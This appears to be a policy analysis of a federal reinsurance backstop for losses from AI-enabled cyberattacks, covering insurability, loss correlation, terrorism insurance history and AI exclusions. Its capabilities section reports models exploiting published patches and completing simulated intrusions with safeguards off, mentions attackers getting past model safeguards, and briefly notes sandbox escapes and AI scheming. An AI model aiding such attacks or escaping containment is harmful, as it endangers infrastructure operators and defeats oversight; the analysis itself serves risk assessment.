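# Designing a public reinsurance backstop for catastrophic AI misuse losses

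## Why private insurers stop covering some catastrophes

A public reinsurance backstop is a government's promise to pay part of insurers' claims after a catastrophe that is too large, or affects too many policyholders at once, for private capital to cover. Several governments have set one up for terrorism. The United States has had a federal program since the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), and the United Kingdom has had Pool Re, a reinsurer that insurers own and the Treasury backs, since 1993. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a similar federal layer of cover for AI losses that the private market cannot absorb.

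Such a scheme might cover losses from AI-enabled attacks, in which a person or group uses an AI model to find targets or weaknesses, or to carry out the attack. An attack on a power grid, a water system or software shared by hundreds of hospitals could bring claims to many insurers in the same week. Whether a government should reinsure those insurers depends first on why they would not carry the risk alone.

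### Premiums, pooling and capital

An insurer charges a fixed premium and promises to pay an uncertain loss. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own losses, such as a port's damaged cranes or the income it loses while it is shut. Liability cover pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, such as port customers who sue. Criminals do not insure their attacks, but the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, points out that a victim's cyber policy can pay for an attack in which the criminals used AI. Much of the cost of AI-enabled attacks would therefore reach insurers as first-party claims.

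An insurer's premiums have to cover average losses, expenses and a return on capital, which is the money the owners put at risk so that the insurer can pay claims in a bad year. How much capital it needs depends on whether the losses it covers are independent. In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in any year. The average annual loss is $100,000 per business, or $100 million in all. The insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, and its owners want a return of 8% a year on their capital.

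If the losses are independent, about ten businesses have one in a typical year. The standard deviation of that count is a little over three, and fewer than one year in 200 brings more than 19 losses, so the insurer needs $190 million. Suppose instead that all 1,000 losses have a single cause, so that in any year either every business has its loss or none does. Each business's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the average annual total is still $100 million. But the insurer now needs $10 billion, because a year with losses that large comes once a century on average.

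| | Independent losses | Losses that all come together |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed to pay in 199 years of 200 | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed on top of average-loss premiums | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $107,200 | $892,000 |

Few businesses would pay $892,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10 million, so this market can disappear even if no one behaves badly or miscalculates.

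Real portfolios lie between these two cases, and even a small correlation can leave the insurer with substantial risk. If each of n policies has losses with standard deviation σ, and any two policies have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As the insurer sells more policies, this shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, which is why insurance works, but it never falls below σ√ρ if ρ is positive. In the example σ is about $995,000, so a correlation of only 0.01 keeps the standard deviation above about $99,500 per policy, which is roughly the size of the average loss.

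The 199-in-200 standard also has an awkward edge. If the shared disaster came once in 300 years rather than once in 100, an insurer could meet the standard while holding no capital against it, and would be insolvent in the year it came. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes insurers as already carrying unpriced exposure of this sort to AI catastrophes, in policies that make no mention of AI. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk.)

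Insurers usually handle losses too big for one company by buying reinsurance, which pays part of the claims they owe. A reinsurer can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, and because the two are unrelated, it regains some of the benefit of pooling on a larger scale. This stops working when one cause can reach policyholders everywhere, which insurers call accumulation risk. CSIS argues that AI creates this risk because thousands of unrelated companies now run the same few models, so a defect in one model could produce losses at every company that uses it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a smaller case in which a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line passes an entire faulty run, so that one bad unit becomes thousands of identical claims. In an attack, the shared element could also be ordinary software. If many operators (the companies and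 public bodies that run infrastructure) have the same unpatched flaw, an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them.

### What an adversary adds

Scarce data do not necessarily make a risk uninsurable. Trout recounts that nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet they estimated the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest US government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. Unlike a reactor, however, an attacker may change their behavior in response to an inspection.

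This weakens the most basic tool of insurance pricing, the record of past losses. Ten years without an attack may mean that attackers were deterred, lacked the skill, or were still preparing. If a new AI model supplies the missing skill, the old record no longer reflects the risk. *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026) lists the same features among the difficulties insurers faced with terrorism after 2001: little historical data, events that are neither random nor accidental, and a high accumulation of risk.

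Insurers may also have less reason to pay for precautions against attacks than for precautions against fire. When one homeowner makes a house fire-resistant, the neighbors are safer too, and Trout uses this example to show why an insurer that covers the whole street has good reason to pay for fire safety. But an attacker who finds one port well defended may try the next. If the same insurer covers both ports, it has then given the first a discount without much reducing its own expected loss. This is less of a problem when an attacker wants one particular target, or when the precaution is a fix to software that every port uses, which protects them all.

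Another problem is that insurers and their customers may both know little about the risk of terrorism or a state-sponsored cyberattack. In most insurance markets, the worry is instead that the customer knows more than the insurer. Intelligence agencies may hold the best evidence of who is planning an attack, but they cannot share it with underwriters without exposing their sources. A government that carries part of the risk at least has access to that evidence and some power to act on it.

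Trout expects AI risk to involve less of this adversarial element than cyber risk does, at least as long as AI systems are not themselves scheming against their makers. That is plausible for chatbots that give bad advice. But in deliberate misuse an adversary causes the losses, so Trout's nuclear example is less reassuring there.

### A checklist for insurability

Insurers' standard way of organizing these difficulties is a list of nine criteria that a risk should meet if private insurers are to cover it. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set them out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images, code and the like.

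| Berliner's criterion | What it requires | The concern with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a way insurers can predict | Failures are hard to call random where no one validates systems properly |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case is within insurers' means | Failures or misuse could spread across industries |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation could make typical losses very high |
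| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Little data so far, though enough losses are likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer can see what it is insuring | Insurers struggle to check how customers run their AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts small firms most |
| Coverage limits | The insurer offers enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
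| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some outputs are harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS relies heavily on this assessment but reports its result in three different ways. In its summary, generative AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five more. Its list of key judgments has three failures, including loss frequency, and six criteria at risk. Its fullest account has three failures, five strained criteria and one that poses little difficulty, but loss frequency is not among the failures. The three criteria that stand out in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the summary of the Geneva Association's original report, are maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. In the full report, loss frequency is instead the criterion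 on which conditions are expected to improve.

The Geneva Association's ratings, which it calls "inherently subjective", cover businesses that use generative AI. It mentions automated cyberattacks under maximum possible loss, but much of its concern is with false outputs, copyright and bias. Its verdict therefore applies only partly to AI-enabled attacks. Copyright law hardly matters when an attack floods a pumping station, for example. Maximum possible loss matters at least as much, and randomness looks like a bigger problem than in the original assessment, because an attacker chooses the time and target.

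### Terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial insurance policies normally covered terrorism, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony that Congress's audit office gave six weeks after the attacks. Policies often did not mention terrorism, and insurers paid because nothing in the wording let them refuse.

Insurers paid about $32.5 billion ($42.1 billion in 2012 dollars) for the September 11 attacks, according to Senate testimony by Hartwig (2013) of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. PR Newswire's *Terrorism and Insurance* (2014), which carries a later statement from the institute, calls this the largest insurance loss in history at the time. The claims came under many kinds of policy, including property and business interruption, so lines of insurance that insurers had considered separate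 lost money at the same time.

Insurers could pay those claims, but both they and reinsurers told GAO that October that they could not price the next attack. By early 2002 reinsurers had largely stopped offering the protection insurers normally relied on. Without it, each insurer faced the full loss on all the policies it had written in a single district or tower. Insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Hemenway reports that most regulators had agreed by early 2002. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) reports that insurers wanted the exclusions because they believed they could not estimate how often attacks would come or how much they would cost.

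The damage then spread to businesses that had not been attacked. Banks often lend for a large building only if the owner insures it, so an owner who can't get insurance may be unable to borrow. In February 2002, GAO saw signs that some properties and businesses could not find enough terrorism cover at any price. It warned that the problem would grow as more contracts came up for renewal and could slow the economic recovery. Trout's claim that major construction projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt" is stronger than GAO's account, which described a drag on the economy that was just beginning.

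Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the federal government pays a large share of insurers' losses from any attack that the Treasury certifies. Congress meant the program to be temporary. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004) explains that it was to help businesses get cover while the industry worked out how to supply it alone after December 2005. Congress has since extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. By late September 2026 both chambers had approved another seven years, though *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that their bills still differed on key thresholds. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the government has kept the market going for 24 years without paying a claim. Private insurers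 have not shown that they could provide the cover without the program.

Reinsurers have also withdrawn cover in other countries, under different circumstances. In Britain, they stopped covering commercial property against terrorism after Irish Republican Army bombings in the City of London, which led to the creation of Pool Re in 1993. Insurers pay premiums into this mutual reinsurer, and the Treasury lends it money if its funds run out.

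French law already required property insurers to cover terrorism, so they could not exclude it when reinsurers withdrew in late 2001. Instead, they formed a pool, GAREAT, which began operating in 2002. Its members share large commercial risks, and the state guarantees losses above the pool's share.

Australia created the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC) in 2003, after insurers there, too, stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. The ARPC is a public body that sells reinsurance to insurers, and the federal government guarantees its obligations.

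### The AI exclusions of 2026

Insurers now appear to be treating AI much as they treated terrorism in the winter of 2001. Most business policies have covered AI-related losses because, as with terrorism before then, their wording did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard policy wording used by much of the American market, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. The broadest form applies to commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Claims Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Two narrower forms exclude only some of these.

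By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these AI exclusion forms or their own versions. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported that month that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, of 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force.

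These figures are easy to overread because they count regulatory filings, and one national insurer can make dozens of those. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Insurance Business, 2026) presents the same count in its headline as a number of policies, which the count does not support. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer who follows the filings told Claims Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risk, since harsh exclusions make a policy harder to sell. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh,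 has also warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

A further difference from 2001, which matters more for attacks on infrastructure, is that the ISO forms change liability policies. A utility that hackers shut down would look first to its own property or cyber policy, where the treatment of AI varies. The Geneva Association found some insurers extending cyber cover to AI-driven attacks and others starting to exclude generative AI from it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found some losses expressly covered, some covered only because the policy did not mention them, and some excluded. The liability exclusions could still matter after an attack, because the broadest ISO form, as Lyons describes it, applies to harm arising out of generative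 AI, and an insurer might try to apply it to harm from an attacker's AI as well as the policyholder's own.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect explicit AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from tiny beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. Demand should not be the obstacle, since over 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers the Geneva Association surveyed felt they needed cover for AI risks. Supply is more limited, with specialist AI policies covering at most $25–50 million per customer, according to CSIS. The cyber insurance market also took about 20 years to mature.

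Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary AI liability. Chatbot errors and biased hiring tools will produce a steady stream of claims, and insurers are good at learning from those. But they also advise considering each category of AI loss separately, so that conclusions about one are not applied to the rest, and a catastrophic attack is a different category. The insurer in the earlier example might learn from experience whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1% or closer to 2%, but it would still need someone to provide nearly $10 billion in capital.

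## How large and how correlated the losses could be

Published estimates of the cost of a catastrophic cyberattack range from a few billion dollars to a trillion, and nearly all of the large estimates come from models. Insurers and the backstop behind them would pay less than the total cost, because victims insure only part of what they lose.

### How one weakness becomes many claims

A single cyberattack could produce claims on many types of policies that insurers priced separately, as the September 11 attacks did. Suppose hundreds of water utilities, ports and hospitals manage their computers with the same software, and an attacker compromises it. The operators shut down and claim on first-party policies for lost income and the cost of restoring their systems. A factory that loses its water supply may claim too, if its policy covers interruptions at a supplier. If the attack reaches the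 control equipment that opens valves and circuit breakers, pumps may burn out or a plant may flood, leading to property claims. Injured workers claim workers' compensation. Customers and neighbors may sue the operators, and the operators may sue the software's maker, so liability insurers could have to pay as well.

GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes several attacks that partly followed this path. In 2021 attackers spread ransomware to about 1,500 organizations through Kaseya's IT management software. The same year, the Colonial Pipeline Company found ransomware on its IT network and disconnected some control systems as a precaution. This stopped the whole pipeline and caused brief gasoline shortages across the southeastern United States. In February 2022 an attack on the satellite internet company Viasat disrupted a German manufacturer's remote operation of more than 5,000 wind turbines.

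Control equipment is also slow to fix. GAO explains that operators often have to take it offline to install a security update, so a company that has to keep the power on may delay. Many of the components are old, and their designers did not plan for cyberattacks.

Shared technology can cause widespread losses even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, cites that failure as evidence that one piece of faulty code can bring down millions of systems. In November 2026 a defective fix at Microsoft left most users of its Exchange Online service without email for almost 24 hours. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that cyber policies commonly pay for lost income only after a waiting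 period of 8 or 12 hours. The outage lasted longer than that, but a policyholder would still have to prove that it lost income. Both failures were accidents that the vendors wanted to end quickly, whereas an attacker may try to prolong an outage.

### Measured losses and modeled losses

NotPetya is a common benchmark for a cyber catastrophe. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence planted malware in a Ukrainian company's tax software, and the malware spread by itself through networks around the world. GAO puts the damage at about $10 billion, which is an after-the-event estimate of the economic loss. Insurers paid only part of it. Some refused to pay at all because they considered the attack an act of war, which led to years of litigation.

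Estimates of what a single catastrophic cyberattack might cost the United States range from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. GAO took this range from a review of existing studies that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published in 2020. The estimates come from scenarios, in which researchers imagine an attack, assume how far it spreads and how long it lasts, and calculate the cost. The range therefore mostly reflects differences in those assumptions, and it gives no probability for either end. CISA's review also found that the median incident cost an organization between $56,000 and $1.7 million, so insurers' experience with everyday losses is little help in judging the trillion-dollar case.

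Even estimates of past losses can differ more than a hundredfold. For 2016, victims reported to the FBI about $470 million in losses from the four most common types of incident. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost $57–109 billion that year, based on changes in companies' share prices after attacks became public. The FBI's total is too low because many victims do not report attacks or leave out lost business, but the larger figure comes from a model rather than from recorded losses.

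Each year, as part of the TRIA program, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. This exercise comes closer to what the designers of a backstop need. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the 2026 scenario and propose a similar exercise for AI. In it, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week.

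That assumption matters a great deal because a company that can work from backups for a few days may not be able to do so for a month. An earlier scenario, in which an attack on nuclear power plants released radioactive material, produced total losses of more than $240 billion. The exercise also covers much more of the market than private ones do. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, while 57 underwriting firms took part in the 2023 disaster scenarios at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. But having more insurers use the same scenario does not make it more likely to be right.

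### What insurers would owe

Insurers collected about $9.46 billion in US cyber premiums in 2025, according to state regulators' figures summarized in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Their loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was 53%, which implies claims of roughly $5 billion. Abraham and Sharkey give $16.6 billion for the US market, which looks more like a worldwide total. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies gives just over $14 billion, apparently for the whole world.

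The regulators' report also cites an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents. If that share held in a $1 trillion attack, insurers would owe $10 billion, or about one year's US cyber premiums. If insurers covered 20% of the losses, they would owe $200 billion, or 21 years' premiums. A backstop's exposure therefore depends as much on the insured share of losses as on the size of the attack.

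The 1% figure is probably too low for an attack on infrastructure. It reflects the many small businesses that have no cyber insurance, while large operators are more likely to buy it. Their property and liability policies may also pay for some of the damage. But policies have limits, and GAO found that insurers were starting to exclude cyber warfare and infrastructure outages.

| Figure | Type of loss | Where it comes from |
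|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017: about $10 billion worldwide | Economic | Estimate made after the event |
| Four common incident types, US, 2016: about $470 million | Economic | Victims' reports to the FBI, incomplete |
| All malicious cyber activity, US, 2016: $57–109 billion | Economic | Model using share prices |
| One catastrophic attack on the US: $2.8 billion to $1 trillion | Economic | Scenarios |
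| US cyber insurance claims, 2025: roughly $5 billion | Insured | Calculated from premiums and the loss ratio |

Comparisons of individual losses with insurance claims also suggest that insurers pay for a small part of the losses. The cyber risk company Cyberwrite compared 26 major incidents with data on 69,683 insurance claims. Half of large companies' claims were above about $283,000, and the top 2.5% were above $22 million. Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* that some of the major incidents cost up to 140 times Cyberwrite's benchmark for the largest claims. Cyberwrite sells models that estimate such losses, and well-documented incidents tend to be unusually bad ones.

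The other source is a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders at organizations that run physical equipment by computer. Asked what their most serious operational incident had led to, 43% named downtime and 40% a safety incident or hazard, but only 23% an insurance claim (Hinton, 2026, *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million*). The survey included no question about why claims were less common, but some losses may have been smaller than the policies' deductibles.

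Cyber insurance does not appear to be failing now. Prices in the United States had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, and in 2025 insurers placed more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors. The case for a backstop rests on losses far larger than ordinary claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re argues that "extreme cyber accumulation" by definition exceeds what private companies can carry (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). But this definition does not specify how much private insurers could pay before the government does, and Swiss Re has a commercial interest in where that limit is set.

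### Shared tools and shared targets

AI could make losses more correlated because attackers use the same tools or because victims depend on the same technology. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report from the cyber risk modeler CyberCube, treats these separately. AI improves attackers' methods, and can also be a "single point of failure" that many companies rely on, as cloud services and ordinary software already are.

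The difference affects how much capital an insurer needs. In the earlier example, 1,000 businesses have ten losses of $10 million each in an average year. Suppose attackers all use the same AI model, but the businesses have no technology in common. In nine years out of ten, each business has a 0.8% chance of a loss. In the tenth year, a stronger model is available and the chance rises to 2.8%. Attackers still have to break into each business separately, so even the bad year brings only about 28 losses. The insurer needs about $370 million to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200.

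Now suppose that 400 of the businesses run the same software, and once a century an attacker exploits a flaw in it to attack all 400. Other attacks cause six losses a year on average, so the overall average is still ten, but the insurer now needs about $4 billion.

| What is shared | Average losses per year | Money needed to pay in 199 years of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $190 million |
| Attackers' AI model | 10 | $370 million |
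| Software at 400 businesses | 10 | $4 billion |
| One cause for all 1,000 losses | 10 | $10 billion |

Insurers have some experience of attackers getting better tools. In 2019 a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep and the spread of ransomware for hire contributed to a 30-point rise in US cyber insurers' average loss ratio, according to CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026). Insurers responded by raising prices and, later, by tightening their underwriting. CyberCube's models give a 25% chance that loss ratios will exceed plan by at least 10 points in a year, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a chance in the low single digits of 30. On 2025 premiums, a 30-point rise would cost US insurers about $2.8 billion. Private insurers can survive a loss of that kind and price it into the next year's policies, but they would have no time to adjust if an attacker exploited one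 flaw at thousands of policyholders within a week.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can protect every potential victim at once by strengthening its safeguards or cutting off an attacker's account. A flaw in shared software is harder to fix, because its maker has to write a patch and every operator then has to install it.

Victims can also use the same AI model, which Leung and colleagues consider the clearest new problem in insuring AI. The total loss is hard to estimate in advance. Laux and colleagues point out that an insurer scanning a company from outside can see that it uses, say, Claude, but can't easily tell what for. A hospital that uses the model to draft letters would hardly notice an outage, whereas one that uses it to schedule operations might have to cancel them.

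### What AI changes

An attacker has to find a software flaw and then develop a way to exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at both to release generally. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on each ability. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval was wide, at 3 to 13 months ahead.

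The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that developers had already searched with other AI tools.

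In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Later models have gone further. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had completed a much harder test, in which the network had stronger defenses and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what OpenAI's customers can make the models do.

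Safeguards hinder attackers much less when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then run the model and remove its restrictions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found a similar gap. Kimi, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new test networks, though neither completed the hardest one. If the gap stays this short, restricting a model gives insurers about half a year before many more attackers have an equally capable one.

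Attackers are also getting faster. The average time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours, according to CrowdStrike figures in the regulators' report. One reason is that a fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that led Epoch's index. The model turned fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. By contrast, the median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting.

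It is less certain that faster attacks on shared software would also happen at the same time, and an episode in October 2026 gives some reason for doubt. Developers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws together known as PHP2Shell. Attack attempts soon ran into the millions. Howard (2026), in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, reports that the ratings agency AM Best, CyberCube and Moody's responded by warning that AI was increasing the potential for systemic losses. CyberCube noted that PHP is also built into products whose owners cannot fix it themselves and may not know it is there.

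Yet two weeks after the fixes came out, insurers had received few claims. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) describes two explanations from the cyber insurer Coalition. First, criminals usually wait weeks after a break-in before they demand a ransom or steal data. Second, vulnerable servers run many different versions of PHP, so an attack that gives control of one often fails on the next. CyberCube expected a long series of losses that would shrink as companies installed the fixes, rather than a single catastrophe.

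The variety among those servers had protected their owners because adapting an attack to each version took a lot of work. AI may remove some of that protection. According to the security training company OffSec, researchers used AI to build a working PHP2Shell attack in a week, which would once have taken a top team months. If adapting an attack to each version becomes just as easy, software that looks varied to an insurer could behave more like the 400 identical systems in the example. This is still a conjecture, since no AI-enabled attack has yet caused insured losses on the scale of NotPetya. But it suggests that insurers should be careful about basing their accumulation limits on how slowly past claims arrived.

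Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. One participant, Palo Alto Networks, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although it did not find entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI notes that the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves developers a good deal of time.

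In principle this could lower accumulation risk, but some organizations will benefit more than others. A hospital that updates its office computers within days of a fix being published is safer. A power company that has to wait months for a scheduled shutdown may be in more danger until it installs the fix, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack equipment that still has the flaw.

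## Whose losses are covered and who must take part

A government that wants to reinsure losses from AI-enabled attacks has to decide whose insurance it will support. Terrorism pools support the victims' own policies, such as the property insurance on a bombed building. US nuclear law instead makes the company that runs a reactor pay for harm to the public and requires it to carry liability cover. An AI backstop could likewise reinsure the policies of operators and their customers, or the liability cover of the developer whose model the attacker misused.

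### One attack on a power grid

In a hypothetical case, a group gets past the safeguards on a developer's AI model and uses it to find a flaw in an electricity company's control software. The group then burns out several large transformers, leaving a region without power for ten days. The losses come to $20 billion.

| Victims | Total loss | Covered by commercial insurance | Injury or physical damage |
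|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Businesses without power | $14 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Households | $4 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion |

The last column matters because American courts often refuse damages for lost income to people who suffered no injury or property damage. A restaurant might recover the cost of food that spoiled in its freezers, but probably not the income it lost during ten days without customers.

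Suppose the government reinsures the victims' policies. The electricity company and the businesses claim from their own insurers, which pay $6 billion and recover part of it from the backstop. Nobody has to find out which model the attackers used or whether its developer was careless. But the victims bear the other $14 billion, including everything the households lost. The insurers may sue the developer to get their money back, but they would have to prove fault, as any other plaintiff would.

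If the government instead reinsures the developer's liability, people with no insurance can also claim, and the victims could receive up to $7 billion. But they first have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness led to the blackout. The developer would probably reply that its safeguards were reasonable and that the attackers' crime was the real cause. If a court agrees, the developer owes nothing, so neither its insurer nor the backstop pays.

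Victims are even worse off if the attackers ran their own copy of an open-weight model. Its developer had no account to close and no record of what the attackers did. If the developer is a foreign company with no assets in the United States, victims might win in court and still collect nothing. Such a company may also never have bought the liability policy that the backstop was supposed to reinsure.

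| Source of the attackers' model | Backstop for victims' policies | Backstop for the developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| A careless developer | Insurers pay $6 billion and recover part of it | Victims receive up to $7 billion |
| A developer that took reasonable care | Same | Victims receive nothing, unless the law makes developers liable without fault |
| Open weights from a developer beyond the reach of US courts | Same | Victims probably receive nothing |

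The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) told the Treasury in May 2026 that TRIA's program did not suit cyber risk, because terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the losses that companies buy cyber insurance to cover. FDD wants a separate federal program to reinsure the risks that cyber policies already cover. Such a program could help the victims of the grid attack even if the attackers only wanted a ransom.

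### Who has to offer, buy or join

The $6 billion in the example depends on the victims having bought insurance that covers the attack, and under TRIA many would not have. Insurers must offer cover on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), but TRIA does not set the price, and customers can refuse the cover. If they do, they may negotiate narrower cover with the insurer.

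The duty applies only to certain lines of insurance, including commercial property, general liability, products liability and workers' compensation, along with cyber policies written in those lines. It does not apply to professional liability insurance, which technology companies usually use to cover mistakes in their products and services. TRIA is therefore mainly a backstop for victims and may not cover a developer's most relevant policy.

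In 2025, 76% of policies included terrorism cover, but these policies accounted for 56% of premiums and 41% of property limits. A limit is the most a policy will pay. The share of policies is higher because it counts a corner shop's policy the same as an oil refinery's. If the victims of the grid attack had bought terrorism cover at the national rate for property limits, their insurers would owe about $2.5 billion instead of $6 billion.

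The property figure had been 51% a year earlier, while the liability figure rose from 59% to 77% of limits. The U.S. Treasury could not tell whether buyers had changed their minds about terrorism or the wider insurance market had changed. Price does not look like the main obstacle. Policies that bring in about 31% of premiums include terrorism cover at no extra charge, and where insurers charge for it, the cost averages between 2.3% and 2.8% of the total premium. None of these take-up figures include workers' compensation, which state law requires to cover terrorism.

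Letting customers choose whether to buy insurance can also drive up the price, because those most likely to need it are the most eager to buy it. Insurers call this adverse selection. Suppose 100 operators could each lose $10 million in an attack. Half have a 0.5% chance of this each year and half have a 1.5% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges them all the average expected loss of $100,000. The safer operators expect to lose only $50,000 a year, and if they will pay at most $80,000 for cover, they drop out. The remaining operators have an expected loss of $150,000 each, so the insurer has to raise its price to that amount, and half the operators are left uninsured.

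Under TRIA, high-risk buyers appear to seek out terrorism cover. Policies that cover only terrorism cost $554 per $1 million of limits in 2025, compared with $27 for terrorism cover within a broader policy. The U.S. Treasury takes this as a sign that buyers of the separate policies face a higher risk of attack. But part of the gap comes from differences between types of insurer. Among captives, which companies set up to insure themselves, the figures were much closer, at $892 and $565 respectively.

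A reinsurance pool has the same problem with its member insurers. If members can choose which policies to reinsure, they may reinsure only their riskiest city-center buildings. Pool Re's original rules prevented this. Insurers did not have to join, but members had to offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asked for it, and to reinsure all of that business with the pool. Customers had to buy it for all of their properties in Great Britain or none.

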